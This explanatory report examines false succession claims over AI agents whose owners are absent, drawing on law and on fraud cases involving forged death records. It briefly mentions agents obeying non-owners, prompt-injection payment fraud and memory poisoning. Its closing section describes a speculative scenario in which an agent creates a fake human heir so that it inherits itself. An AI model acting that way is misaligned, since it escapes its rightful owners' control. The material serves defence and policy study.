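# False claims of inheritance, purchase or authority over an AI agent whose owner is absent

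## AI agents that keep running when their owner is gone

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pursues a goal by taking actions. It might send email, order stock, edit files or move money, using the result of each action to choose the next. Unlike a chatbot, which stops once it has answered, a long-running agent can continue for weeks or months without anyone approving the individual steps. During that time, its owner may die, sell the business or lose interest. Someone else may then claim that control of the agent has passed to them and send supporting documents, which may be forged.

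Such a statement is a *succession claim*, and the person who makes it is the *claimant*. Plenty of claimants will be honest, such as a widower winding up his wife's business or a buyer who has paid and wants the passwords. False claims are hard to catch because the owner, who could best refute them, isn't answering.

The usual term for the owner's role is *principal*, from the law of agency. A principal authorizes an agent to pursue a goal, the agent uses its own means and judgment within that authority, and the results bind the principal. The new AI agents fit this pattern closely, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026). An AI agent's principal is the person or organization whose instructions it should follow, usually its owner. An *absent principal* is one who cannot confirm or deny a claim, whether because of death, incapacity,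 dissolution or inattention. The *platform* is the company or service that hosts the agent and can change who controls it.

### What keeps the agent going

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one run to the next, so an agent lasts because of the software around the model. That software keeps a file of standing instructions and memory files that record what the agent has done, and it loads the memory files into the model each time the model starts. It also connects the model to tools such as a browser or a payment service, and stores the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that let a program log in to those tools. The agent often has money too, on a card or in a wallet. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, distinguish agents from the underlying models because agents maintain state, remember past interactions and adapt over time.

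OpenClaw, an open-source program that became very popular in early 2026, has a timer called a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent at intervals to check its objectives and act on them, often while the user is asleep, as Bloomberg Government notes. This loop does not require the user to ever return. Agents of this kind spread quickly. One user had his OpenClaw agent build Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the site had more than 1.5 million registered agents in less than a week, although this is a crude count because one person can register many agents.

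Some agents run businesses. In the spring of 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and gave an agent, Luna, $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Luna is in effect the shop's chief executive, choosing the goods and setting the prices (Bloomberg Law, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). Andon Labs uses teams of agents to run its shops and cafés. A lead agent directs sub-agents for purchasing, customers and logistics (Fortune, 2026), so whoever instructs the lead agent also directs the sub-agents.

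Sources disagree about how far Luna acts alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name on the shop's website, reports that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a digest of press reports, quotes a journalist who found that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions, and a clerk who felt that he was almost running the store himself. By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000. The skeptics may well be right about Luna's abilities, but its working credit card still makes it worth stealing.

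Small-business owners can get something similar, according to the sellers. Light Anchor reports that its agents have run whole online stores for the stores' owners. In the stores Light Anchor now owns, a "CEO" agent manages a $10,000 budget per brand and refers some decisions to a human. Locus offers an agent that has a wallet and runs a person's business by text message. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a hosted agent with email, phone and banking that is supposed to run any company by itself.

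### Three meanings of "owner"

Andon Market's website describes the shop as AI-owned and carries a motto signed "Luna, Owner". This is legally wrong because an AI agent has no legal personhood, holds no title to assets and cannot be sued in its own name, as Bloomberg Government points out. Andon Labs' founders signed the lease. But the word "owner" has three meanings, which people rarely notice because all three usually apply to the same person.

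The *owner in law* has title to the business and its money, and is the party to the contract with the platform. The *key holder* is whoever has the password to the hosting account or the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone with that private key can spend what is in the wallet, whatever a court decides about who owns it. The *person the agent obeys* is the one whose messages it treats as instructions. For Luna this is "the Board", which it consults when it gets stuck.

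While a shopkeeper is alive and well, she owns her agent, holds its password and is the person it takes instructions from. When she dies, ownership passes to her estate, the password may be on a phone in a relative's drawer, and the agent's settings still name her email address as the source of instructions. The agent will obey anybody who gets into that mailbox. It may also obey messages from other addresses, since agents in the case studies of *Agents of Chaos* complied with people who were not their owners.

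Someone who makes a false succession claim asserts legal ownership of an agent in order to become its key holder or the person it obeys. Forgery never makes the claimant the legal owner, but they can gain control without legal ownership. The agent's obedience doesn't make them its principal either, because the principal is the one whose instructions it *should* follow.

### What an attacker can seize

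The agent's instructions and memory files are the least obvious target. Someone who can alter them needs no passwords, because the agent keeps using its own, now for that person's purposes. The change lasts because the software rereads the files at every start. Just reading the files can also be useful, since they may contain customers' details, suppliers' terms and the owner's habits. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways, including memory poisoning, within ten days in July 2026.

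A false claimant can benefit sooner by taking credentials or funds. A payment from the shop's balance may be impossible to recover, and a copied password keeps working after somebody switches the agent off. The password may also open accounts the agent never used, such as a private mailbox or a supplier's system.

The hosting account gives an attacker the most control over the agent. Its holder can rewrite the instructions, read the memory, use or replace the credentials and shut everyone else out. Where the platform also supplies the wallet, as Locus does, the attacker is likely to get the money too. The platform's records will then show the attacker as the customer, so a real heir who turns up later will have to prove their claim. A platform that kept good records can return the account, but nobody can take back what the attacker has read in the agent's memory.

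Whom a claimant has to convince depends on what he wants. The agent itself can disclose its memory, send money or start taking orders from a new address, so he can try to persuade the agent to do any of these. If he wants the hosting account and doesn't have the password, he can get it only through the platform's staff or its account-recovery software.

### Ways of being absent

An owner may have died, been incapacitated by a stroke or advanced dementia, or stopped paying attention. A company that owned an agent may have dissolved, leaving no director to contact. An owner may also have lost her password or keys, and because she is anxious to get back in, she can look very much like an impostor to a platform.

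NHI Mgmt Group's *Ghost agents expose a runtime governance gap in AI identity* describes workplace agents that keep running after the employee who created them has left. They log in with their own keys, which stay valid when the employer closes the employee's account. The problem may be widespread. NHI Mgmt Group's *Zombie agent governance is the next offboarding problem* reports that 55% of organizations have no central way to shut down an agent that goes rogue or whose owner has left. The figure deserves some caution because the article draws on a blog post by JumpCloud, which sells software for managing logins.

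An owner's death, stroke or long holiday can look the same to an agent, which has only its messages, the results its tools return and the date. None of these events by itself adds anything to those inputs. The timer still fires, customers still order, and the hosting bill is still paid by card or from revenue. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) observes that agents on a blockchain are in the same position.

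Leibo and colleagues describe a possible case in which an agent earns its own server costs, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm for which nobody is left to answer. They cite ships as a precedent, because a court can arrest and sell a ship whose owner is out of reach. That remedy suits someone with a grievance against the agent, but seizing the agent would not establish whether a person who claims to succeed the owner is entitled to take the owner's place.

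An agent with a browser might find something by looking for an obituary or checking a company register. The owner's silence is poor evidence by itself, because what it suggests depends on the owner's habits. Four months without a message means a good deal if the owner used to write every morning, but almost nothing if they set up the agent so they would never have to think about the shop again. Silence also doesn't help the agent tell an honest claimant from a dishonest one, because a thief can look for agents whose owners are as silent as a real heir's relative would be.

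### A shop with a silent owner

Suppose a woman runs an online shop by herself. A hosted agent answers customers, reorders stock, pays suppliers and adjusts prices every day. It controls $100,000, the sum that Luna started with. The owner has not written to it for four months. Then a stranger sends a death certificate with her name on it and asks for control.

The agent can write to her and wait, but it will get no reply whether she is dead, in hospital or no longer reading the shop's mail. The stranger may be her brother, who had no reason to contact the shop before. If he is her rightful successor, turning him away or stalling him for months is a *wrongful refusal*, and the agent keeps spending money that belongs to the estate. (Luna's balance fell by $40,000 in about five months.) If he is a fraud, giving him control is a *wrongful handover*, and he could take the whole balance the same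 afternoon. The owner, if she is alive, may find out only when she next checks on the shop.

### The record so far

A brief search of the web, news reports and research preprints in December 2026 found no real case in which a false heir, buyer or representative took over an AI agent. Hu and Fangting imagine one in a design fiction paper.

The closest real event involved Instagram accounts rather than AI agents. From about April 17, 2026 until early June, attackers took over accounts by asking an AI support assistant run by Meta, Instagram's owner, to send verification codes to their own email addresses. Meta notified at least 20,225 people, according to Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026). The method worked on any account without two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of the password. The attackers didn't need to forge a will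 or a contract, because the system did not properly check that the address matched the one on file. Meta blamed a bug in a separate piece of code and maintained that the AI tool had worked as intended. If that is right, the episode is weak evidence about how easily a model can be deceived by a false story, and better evidence of what happens when a recovery process relies on contact details supplied by the claimant. One of the stolen profiles had links to the Obama-era White House, according to The News International's *Hackers hijacked 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI chatbot* (2026). That administration left office in 2017, so this profile is the closest the case comes to one with an absent owner.

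Other incidents are less closely related. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) describes two campaigns in 2026 that used hidden instructions on web pages to make agents send unauthorized payments, but the attackers did not claim to own the agents. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1067* does involve false claims of ownership. Fraudsters allegedly used forged IDs and face-altering software on video calls to pose as people with claims against FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, and sold those claims to two companies for more than $5.6 million. The victims were human buyers, and no AI agent was transferred.

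The lack of a recorded case is only mildly reassuring, because agents with their own money are new and few have yet run long enough to outlive an owner. A successful theft would also be unusually hard to notice. The owner would be dead or not looking, the agent would keep working, and the platform's log would show a routine change of account holder with a death certificate attached.

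## What someone must show to take over another person's agent

Even a genuine death certificate would not entitle the stranger to the shop's agent. It is evidence that a woman of that name has died, but he must also show that control of the agent passed to somebody and that he is that person. A complete succession claim has five links, and one false link defeats it:

1. The old principal no longer has authority over the agent, for example because she died or sold the business.
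2. A law, a contract or an earlier instruction passes control to whoever holds a certain role, such as executor or buyer.
3. This agent is among the things that pass.
4. A particular person or company holds that role.
5. The claimant is that person, or truly acts for that person or company.

Most documents support only one or two of these. In Florida, any adult can get a certified death record that omits the cause of death, according to the Florida Department of Health's *Requesting a Death Certificate*, so having one is no evidence that the holder inherits anything or even knew the dead woman. A will can name an executor, but it is no evidence that its author is dead. A passport is evidence only of the claimant's identity.

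Small doubts about each link add up. If a platform is 95% sure of each of five links and the links are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 77%. To be 95% sure of the whole claim, the platform would need to be about 99% sure of each link. Real links are seldom independent, since a person who forged the will has probably forged the identity card too. But however the links depend on one another, 95% confidence in each puts the chance that all five hold between 75% and 95%.

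### How death ends an agent's authority

American lawyers often start from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law that courts can choose to follow. Under section 3.07, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal's death ends her agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of the death. (Actual authority is what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants him to do, based on what she has told or shown him.) If a shop owner dies on Monday and her human assistant, who hasn't heard, orders candles on Tuesday, he still has authority to order them. He loses it on Wednesday, when her brother phones with the news. The court in *In re Capuzzi Estate* explained that a principal's death doesn't undo what an agent has already completed.

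Under the previous Restatement's harsher rule, quoted in *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, the principal's death generally ended the agent's authority even without notice. In *Weber v. Bridgman* (1889), Hartwig held a genuine power of attorney from Weber, and Bridgman dealt with him without knowing that Weber had died. The court held the act void. Modern statutes can protect people in Bridgman's position. The New Hampshire statute, as published by the state's General Court, protects anyone who acts in good faith under a power of attorney without actually knowing that it has ended.

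Under the Restatement, a principal's incapacity also ends an agent's authority once the agent has notice that the incapacity is permanent or that a court has ruled on it. The Restatement does not list the principal's silence as a ground for ending authority. Authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent, but four months of silence would hardly suggest that to someone hired to run a shop unattended.

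All this law was written for human agents. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* explains that a computer program is not a legal person, so it can be neither a principal nor an agent in this sense. In law it is an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* notes that the Restatement's commentary takes this view only "at present", and argues that autonomous systems should count as persons, which is so far only a proposal. If the shop's agent is an instrument, it never had any authority for the owner's death to end, and it passes to her estate, still running, along with the stock and the cash.

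*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes the rules for human agents as a specification of harms to avoid, and they remain useful in that way. An agent that keeps spending after it learns of its owner's death does the harm that section 3.07 is meant to prevent, so credible news of a death is a good reason to stop optional purchases. But the news gives no authority to whoever brings it, and if the owner is alive, a false notice of her death does not end the agent's authority.

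Some engineers want agents to respond to an owner's absence much sooner than the law does. Bucci, Caballero and Karp argue in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that software should check authority each time an agent acts, not just when the owner first grants it. As part of this check, the software would infer from the owner's habits and responsiveness whether she can still direct or stop the agent. If she became unresponsive, authority would move to a fiduciary, a person with a legal duty to act in her interest. The draft leaves open who should decide that she has become unresponsive. This gap is serious because a shop owner who takes a long holiday could lose control of her agent.

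### Heirs

Someone who claims to be "the heir" may mean that he is the closest relative, that he stands to receive property, or that he is in charge of the estate. Usually only the person in charge, called the *personal representative*, may act for the estate. He collects what the dead person owned, pays the debts and distributes the rest.

"Next of kin" is mostly a label for an emergency contact. In England it is not a legal appointment and it lapses at death, according to Higgs LLP's *Next of kin*. In North Carolina, being next of kin gives a child no automatic authority over a dead parent's property, according to Pierce Law's *How do I handle a parent's property after death*. A beneficiary has a stronger claim because the will or the law entitles her to a share. But her share comes out of what is left after the debts are paid, and others may have shares too, so she can't simply take the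 agent.

Under *Mass. General Laws c.190B § 3-103*, nobody has the powers of a personal representative until a court or magistrate appoints them and issues "letters", the official proof of appointment. Door County's *Personal Representative*, a page from a Wisconsin probate court, likewise states that a person named in the will has no legal authority until appointed. In England and Wales, the proof is a court order called a grant of representation. An executor, who is named in the will, generally needs one, and an administrator, who acts when there is no will, always does. In *Who is the personal representative when there's no will?*, Munir ranks the relatives who may apply to be administrator, with the spouse or civil partner first, followed by children, parents, brothers and sisters, and then more distant relatives. A creditor may also apply.

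Genuine letters from a probate court prove more of a succession claim than a death certificate does, because they show that a court has accepted that the owner is dead and has put a named person in charge of her estate. The claimant must still show that he is that person and that the agent belonged to the dead woman herself. If she ran the shop through a company, the company still owns the agent, and her shares in it pass through her estate.

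Letters may also restrict what the representative can do, according to the State Bar of Michigan. A representative appointed by another state's court can get local powers in Massachusetts by filing proof with a local court, which suggests that the original letters may not be enough there. Even a fully authorized representative may not get everything. *The Unfinished Digital Estate* (Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe, 2026) reports that the American model law on digital assets gives partial access and otherwise defers to the platform's terms of service.

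Some property passes without a court appointment. In Utah, a successor can collect an estate worth less than $100,000 by signing an affidavit in front of a notary and giving it to the bank or whoever else holds the property. According to the Utah Judiciary's *Small Estates*, this is allowed only if the estate includes no land or buildings, at least 30 days have passed since the death, and nobody has applied to become personal representative. The successor doesn't file the affidavit with a court, so the bank has no court file to check it against.

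An owner can also name a beneficiary to receive an account directly, which may make a probate case unnecessary, according to the Alaska Court System's *Personal Representative Duties and Responsibilities FAQ*. A developer's proposal, *A Post-Mortem Protocol for AI Agents*, would do something similar for agents. The owner would store a kind of will inside the agent, with different levels of access for an executor and a beneficiary. This could settle in advance who takes over, but someone would still have to establish that the owner had died.

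### Buyers

What a buyer must prove depends on how he bought the business. If a company owns the business and he buys all the company's shares, the company still owns the agent and is still the platform's customer. A shareholder does not own the company's property, as the US Supreme Court said of parent companies in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson*. But the purchase lets him change who speaks for the company, because shareholders elect the directors, who elect the officers, as the textbook *Introduction to Business Law* explains. He therefore needs to show the platform that the company has new officers, which proof that he paid for the shares doesn't establish.

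In an asset purchase, a company or individual owner sells particular assets, and the agent has to be among them. An agent can consist of several assets, and a contract might transfer the hosting account and memory files but leave the seller with the wallet. The platform's terms may also require its consent before anyone else takes over the account.

In a merger, the *2025 Delaware Code* (2025) transfers all the property of the merging corporations to the surviving corporation, so the claimant doesn't need a list of assets that includes the agent. The transfer would cover even an agent that nobody at either company remembered. The claimant still has to prove that the merger took effect and that he acts for the surviving corporation.

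### Representatives

A representative claims to speak for the agent's owner, not to own the agent. He may hold a *power of attorney*, a document in which one person authorizes another to act for her. Incapacity used to cancel these documents automatically, which made them useless when people most needed them. DeMott reports that every US jurisdiction now allows a "durable" power that survives incapacity. With a suitable one, a brother could direct the shop's agent while his sister was in a coma. His authority would end when she died, and he would then need a court appointment like anyone else. A power of attorney presented with the owner's death certificate therefore gives the claimant no authority.

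If a company owns the agent, the claimant may show a board resolution, which records a decision by the directors, such as putting the finance manager in charge of the agent. Its value depends on whether the people who signed it were directors at the time. If the company is closing down, a *liquidator* takes over from the directors, sells what the company owns and pays its creditors. The company usually still owns the agent, but the liquidator decides what happens to it.

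People can easily mistake a connection with a company for authority to act for it. DeMott describes a case in which Albert Arillotta emailed the railroad company CSX about buying old railcars for scrap. He had an email address at the domain of Recovery Express, a company where he held no formal position. CSX delivered the cars, he took them apart and hauled them away, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express and lost. The court reasoned that if a company email address were enough to show authority, even the night watchman could sign the same contracts as the president. DeMott explains that a belief in someone's authority has to rest on something the principal (here, Recovery Express) did, however persuasive the supposed representative may be. An AI agent that takes instructions by email could easily make the same mistake as CSX.

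### Impostors, bad successors and family disputes

Someone who pretends to be the old owner is not making a succession claim, because he does not claim that ownership or authority has passed to him. The Instagram attackers were impostors of this kind. A platform can check such a person against what it already knows about its customer, such as her email address. This check is much less useful for someone who claims to be an heir, because the platform would not know a genuine heir either.

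Honest people also impersonate owners. If a widow logs in with her husband's password, the software can't distinguish her from him, even if a court has made her his executor. Flanagan and colleagues want platforms to replace shared passwords with a form of access that records who acted for whom. Until platforms do so, an unexpected login after an owner's death is weak evidence of theft.

A true successor may have bad aims. An executor might plan to keep the shop's money instead of giving it to the beneficiaries, and a buyer might want the customer list to spam everyone on it. Their claims are still true, so giving them control is not a wrongful handover, and better checks on their papers would not stop them because the papers are genuine. The beneficiaries can take the executor to court, and the platform can enforce its usual rules against the buyer.

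Two heirs can also disagree without either lying. One brother may have a will from 2019 that names him executor, while the other has a will from 2024 that the first brother sincerely believes their mother was no longer competent to sign. Even if the platform verified that their mother signed both wills, it would not know which brother was right, and a court would have to decide.

### Three difficult claims

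Suppose the shop owner's estranged daughter sends the platform a real death certificate and her own passport. Her mother owned the agent personally, and no court has appointed anyone to manage the estate. The certificate is good evidence that the mother's control has ended, and the passport shows who the daughter is, but she doesn't yet hold a role with authority to act for the estate. The estrangement doesn't settle the matter. Munir's list of eligible relatives puts children second, after a spouse, and doesn't mention estrangement, though a will could name someone else. Turning her away for now would not be a wrongful refusal, but the platform should take her claim seriously if she comes back with letters in her name.

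Her position could be different if the estate were small. In Minnesota, if the whole estate is worth no more than $75,000, someone who holds a dead person's property must give it to a successor who presents a proper affidavit and a certified death record, according to the Social Security Administration's *Minnesota Small Estates* (2021). The shop's $100,000 puts the estate over that limit and Utah's. If the balance had been $60,000 when the mother died, and she had owned little else, the daughter might not have needed a court appointment. She would still have had to be a successor entitled to the property, and it isn't clear that a hosted agent counts as property in the platform's hands.

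Suppose a buyer has paid for a shop and has a contract the owner really signed. The contract lists the stock, the domain name and the customer records, but not the agent, and the seller no longer answers messages. She may have forgotten the agent, or she may have meant to keep it for her next shop. If the contract also covers "all assets used in the business", the buyer has a decent argument, but the platform can't tell from a genuine signature whether the sale included the agent. He needs the seller's confirmation or a court's ruling. Meanwhile, because he owns the domain name, he can probably receive mail at the address from which the agent takes its instructions, so it may well start obeying him before anyone has decided whether he bought it.

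Suppose a court has put a liquidator in charge of an insolvent company that owns an agent, but the platform's records list only the former chief executive, who still has the password. The liquidator's claim may be entirely sound, and her absence from the records is little evidence against it, because a liquidator is normally a newcomer. The former chief executive may be the one without authority. Under section 3.07, when a company begins a process that will end its existence, its agents lose their actual authority unless other law provides otherwise. The section doesn't make this depend on notice, as it does when an individual dies. The platform should therefore check the appointment with the court. Asking the former chief executive to approve the change would give a veto to someone who may no longer speak for the company, and the creditors would bear the cost of whatever the agent bought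 before he answered.

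## False death notices and forged estate papers

Anyone who claims to be an heir must first show that the owner has died, as the stranger tried to do when he sent the shop's agent a death certificate. The certificate may be a forgery, a real copy of a false record, or a real copy of a true record used by someone with no right to the estate. Phoning the registry would expose a forgery, but the registry would confirm the certificate in the other two cases.

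### How a death becomes a record

State or local law governs death registration in the United States, according to the College of American Pathologists' *U.S. Death Certification Laws by State*, so the details vary. Usually a funeral director fills in the dead person's personal details and a medical certifier states the cause of death. In North Dakota, the certifier may be a physician, physician assistant, nurse practitioner, coroner or the state medical examiner, but only a coroner or the medical examiner may certify an accident, homicide or suicide, according to North Dakota Health and Human Services. The funeral director then checks the whole certificate and files it with the state registrar, according to Oklahoma's guidance for funeral directors.

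Most death registration now happens online. *Social Security Death Data* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how a state's system compares the dead person's details with Social Security's records before it registers the death. The state then reports the death to the Social Security Administration, which adds it to a national list, the Death Master File, and shares the list with other agencies. The comparison can catch a mistyped Social Security number, but it can't establish that the person died.

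A family shows a bank or platform a certified copy of the death certificate. New Jersey prints certified copies on safety paper with a raised seal, and also issues a plain-paper version that has no legal use. In New York, a certified copy is "prima facie evidence", according to FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Public Health Law*, meaning that a court accepts the facts in it unless someone produces evidence against them. These rules depend on someone holding the paper. A platform that receives a scan can't feel the seal, so it loses most of the protection the safety paper was meant to give.

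The letters a court issues to a personal representative are harder to get than a death certificate, but the court relies partly on the certificate when issuing them. A false death record could therefore lead a court to issue genuine letters for the estate of a living person.

### Living people recorded as dead

Most false death records are probably mistakes. Social Security posted about 5.6 million death records in 2025 and later found that 12,504 of them, or 0.22%, were wrong, according to the SSA Office of Inspector General's *Audit Finds Social Security Administration’s Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (2026). Some errors began when a technician typed the wrong number, and others when a relative, a bank or another agency made a false report.

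It is hard to say how many of those false reports were lies. The SSA Office of Inspector General examined a random sample of living people whom Social Security had recorded as dead between 2020 and 2024 before correcting the error. In 45% of the corrections, staff hadn't documented why they had recorded the death or why they removed it. The Social Security Administration (2025) quotes a 2008 audit which found that the agency treated reports from funeral homes, friends and relatives as already verified and posted them immediately. States now supply most of the reports.

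An error rate of about one in 450 ordinarily makes a death record good evidence, but a platform facing a $100,000 claim shouldn't rely on that rate. Almost all of the 5.6 million records concern deaths that nobody had a reason to fake. The 12,504 errors are also only those Social Security has found so far, and an owner who has stopped reading her mail would be slow to report that she was wrongly recorded as dead.

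A false death record also spreads to banks and credit bureaus, which receive Social Security's death data, and the people affected can lose their bank accounts or be unable to get credit, according to the Social Security Advisory Board. To correct the error, the person should visit a local Social Security office with current, original identification, which is difficult for someone in the hospital. Meanwhile, the shop owner's card might stop working and the agent's hosting bill might go unpaid. Her platform would then have a death certificate, a match in a government file and a failed payment. One bad entry could produce all three, even though they look like separate signs that she is dead.

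### A false entry in a real registry

In January 2023 Jesse Kipf, a Kentucky man who owed child support, falsely registered his own death. He logged in to Hawaii's death registry with the username and password of a physician in another state, opened a case for himself, and certified the death with the physician's digital signature. Many government databases then listed him as dead, according to the Justice Department's *Pulaski County Man Sentenced for Cyber Intrusion and Aggravated Identity Theft*. He also broke into other states' death registries and tried to sell access to government and company networks. In August 2024 a judge sentenced him to 81 months in prison for computer fraud and aggravated identity theft.

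The certifier's login failed to stop Kipf's false entry, and everything after it worked as designed, but with a false input. A common defense against forged papers is *issuer confirmation*, which means asking the court, registry or company named on a document whether it issued it, using contact details that the claimant did not supply. This defense would have failed against Kipf's entry because the registry had recorded him as dead.

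Kipf wanted to disappear, not to take anyone's estate. A thief who made the same kind of entry about somebody else would run a greater risk, since a living victim can turn up and object. But an owner who has ignored her shop for four months may not object in time.

### A death notice as bait

In the LastPass case, the attackers didn't need a death certificate. LastPass stores its customers' passwords in an encrypted "vault" that opens with one master password. In mid-October 2025, people began to receive emails with the subject line "Legacy Request Opened (URGENT IF YOU ARE NOT DECEASED)". According to LastPass (2025), the attackers falsely told recipients that a relative had uploaded a death certificate to get into their vault. The emails included an invented case date and priority, the ID number of an invented support agent, and a link to cancel the request. The link led to a fake site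 that asked for the master password. The attackers also phoned people, posing as LastPass staff, and urged them to use the site.

The emails advised recipients to confirm that the message came from LastPass's alert address and never to share their master password with anyone. The address matched because the attackers had *spoofed* it, or faked the sender's identity. LastPass got the first fake site taken down but did not say how many people had entered their passwords.

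Telling an owner that someone has reported her dead is a sensible precaution, and when the attackers succeeded, they did so by imitating that notice. Their targets were people who still read their email. An absent owner wouldn't have seen the message, but her agent might have. If the shop's agent handles her inbox and can use her passwords, it might try to respond to a warning that someone is stealing her accounts, and it could give away the master password while trying to protect it.

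### A real death and an invented debt

Lisa Marie Presley, Elvis Presley's daughter, died in January 2023. That July, lawyers for her daughter, Riley Keough, received an email from a "Kurt Naussany", who claimed that Presley had borrowed $3.8 million from his company in 2018 and pledged Graceland, the family's Memphis estate, as security. He threatened to foreclose unless Keough replied within ten days. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Townsend (2024) traced the company to Lisa Findley, a Missouri woman who used several false names and offered to settle for $2.85 million.

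Findley had a promissory note and a deed of trust that pledged Graceland. Both carried a forged signature of Presley's and the name and seal of a real Florida notary. She filed a creditor's claim in the California court handling Presley's estate, sent the papers to the land registry in Memphis, and advertised an auction for May 23, 2024. Presley had in fact died, and the court did have the claim on file. But a paper in a court file shows only that somebody filed it, and no judge had ruled that the debt existed.

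The papers agreed with one another because one person was behind all of them. Checking with the supposed issuers exposed them as false. The notary swore that she had never met Presley. The bank had not issued the cashier's check that was meant to prove the loan, and postal records showed that the mailing labels were fake. Townsend found that the company was not registered in Florida until May 21, 2024, the day before its answer to Keough's lawsuit was due. According to 5NEWS, Keough's lawyers also pointed out that the note, supposedly signed in 2018, contained language that Florida did not use before 2020.

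On May 22, after an eight-minute hearing, a judge halted the auction scheduled for the next day. He relied on the notary's sworn statement, which he said raised "serious questions regarding the authenticity of the signature", as Good Morning America reported. Findley pleaded guilty to mail fraud in February 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Woman Pleads Guilty to Scheme to Defraud Elvis Presley’s Family* (2025). She was sentenced to 57 months that September, according to the department's *Missouri Woman Sentenced in Scheme to Fraudulently Foreclose on Graceland*.

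Findley posed as a creditor, but a false heir could use the same method, combining a real death with an invented connection to the dead person. Checking the death certificate would not have exposed the fraud to Keough's lawyers. Keough saved Graceland because she knew she had inherited it and could pay lawyers to fight for it. Someone who ran a small online shop alone may leave nobody who knows the agent exists.

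### No common way to check a death

If someone made a false entry like Kipf's about a shop owner, her platform would have no standard way to learn of it or of the registry's correction. Writing for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, Flanagan and colleagues found in March 2026 that no protocol exists for telling online services that a customer has died or lost capacity. Services also have no consistent, trustworthy interface for verifying such a report and no mechanism for withdrawing an incorrect one.

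The US Death Master File only partly helps a platform check whether a customer has died. Government agencies receive the full version, but the public version leaves out the records that come from the states, as GAO notes. The states report most deaths, so a platform that can't find its customer in the public version has very weak evidence that she is alive.

Some countries could do better with MOSIP, open-source software on which governments can build national identity systems. It takes declarations of death from the civil registry and lets organizations that have already verified a person's identity, such as banks, confirm that the person has died. Legally approved bodies can receive notices directly. A death notice can be revoked. Flanagan and colleagues list faked deaths, unreported deaths and manipulation of a person's nominees among the remaining risks.

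Revoking a death notice helps only if the platform learns of it before doing something irreversible. If the platform hands over the agent on Tuesday and the registry withdraws the notice on Thursday, the money may already be gone. MOSIP also covers only the fact of death and leaves the inheritance of accounts to nominees and to each service, under local rules.

### An imagined inheritance law for agents

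*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a 2026 paper by Hu and Fangting, explores what might happen if software handled the whole succession. It is speculative design, a kind of fiction in which writers invent a realistic object from the future to see what could go wrong with it. The object here is a draft technical standard, dated February 20, 2035, for agents on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record kept by thousands of computers, which no single owner can alter or shut down). Hu and Fangting ran no experiment; they developed the story as a contest between designers and attackers, playing both sides in conversation with language models.

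At first, an agent earns enough to cover its running costs and sends its owner the surplus. Whoever holds its private key owns it. When the owner dies, his family has a death certificate, a will and a court order, but no address where they can serve these documents.

The designers respond by requiring every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir. When an owner dies, a registry of deaths notifies the agents' software, and the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If no heir comes forward, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a commons run by the community. ERC-7878, a real Ethereum proposal from 2025, already covers part of this. It lets people leave digital tokens to an heir through a will, with executors, a public obituary and a waiting period. Unlike tokens, an agent would keep trading while the succession was being settled.

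The attackers go for the death registry, in three ways:

- **False death.** They bribe the people who attest to deaths, or invent attesters, and the software gives a living owner's agents to the thief. In the story three attestations cost about as much as a used car, and the owner finds out two days after the registry declares her dead.
- **Suppressed death.** They keep a real death out of the registry. The dead owner's agents carry on, and whoever has the keys collects the income.
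- **Induced death.** A contract that automatically transfers valuable agents when a particular person dies gives the heir, or someone who has arranged to become the heir, a reason to kill that person.

False death is the same problem the shop owner faces, except that it involves a registry instead of a scanned certificate. Suppressed death could easily happen at an ordinary hosted shop too, if an assistant knew the dead owner's password and told nobody she had died. Induced death is less specific to agents, because wills and life insurance already give people a motive for murder, but automatic transfer removes the delay in which a court or an insurer might become suspicious.

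The designers then require several independent attesters, each of whom puts up a deposit. They also delay every transfer and add a challenge window, during which the supposedly dead owner can cancel the claim by proving she is alive. Deposits help only if they are large enough for what is at stake. If a transfer needed three attesters with deposits of $10,000 each, an attacker could reimburse them all for $30,000 and still gain $70,000 from a shop with $100,000. The challenge window has a more serious weakness, which is that an owner in a coma or on a long holiday would miss it just as a dead one would.

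In Hu and Fangting's story these defenses work, but each brings back a registrar, notary or court that the blockchain was built to do without. They also make a verified human identity more valuable, which gives people more reason to fake one.

In the last move, an agent obeys the rules while setting up an empty organization to act as its community, buying identity credentials, and hiring people to pass the biometric checks on behalf of a human who doesn't exist. It names this invented person as its heir. When the real owner dies, or when enough attesters declare her dead, the agent inherits itself, and the registry lists the invented person as its verified human owner. The designers can always add a stricter identity check, but the agent can then try to pass that one too, so the paper identifies no natural end to the contest.

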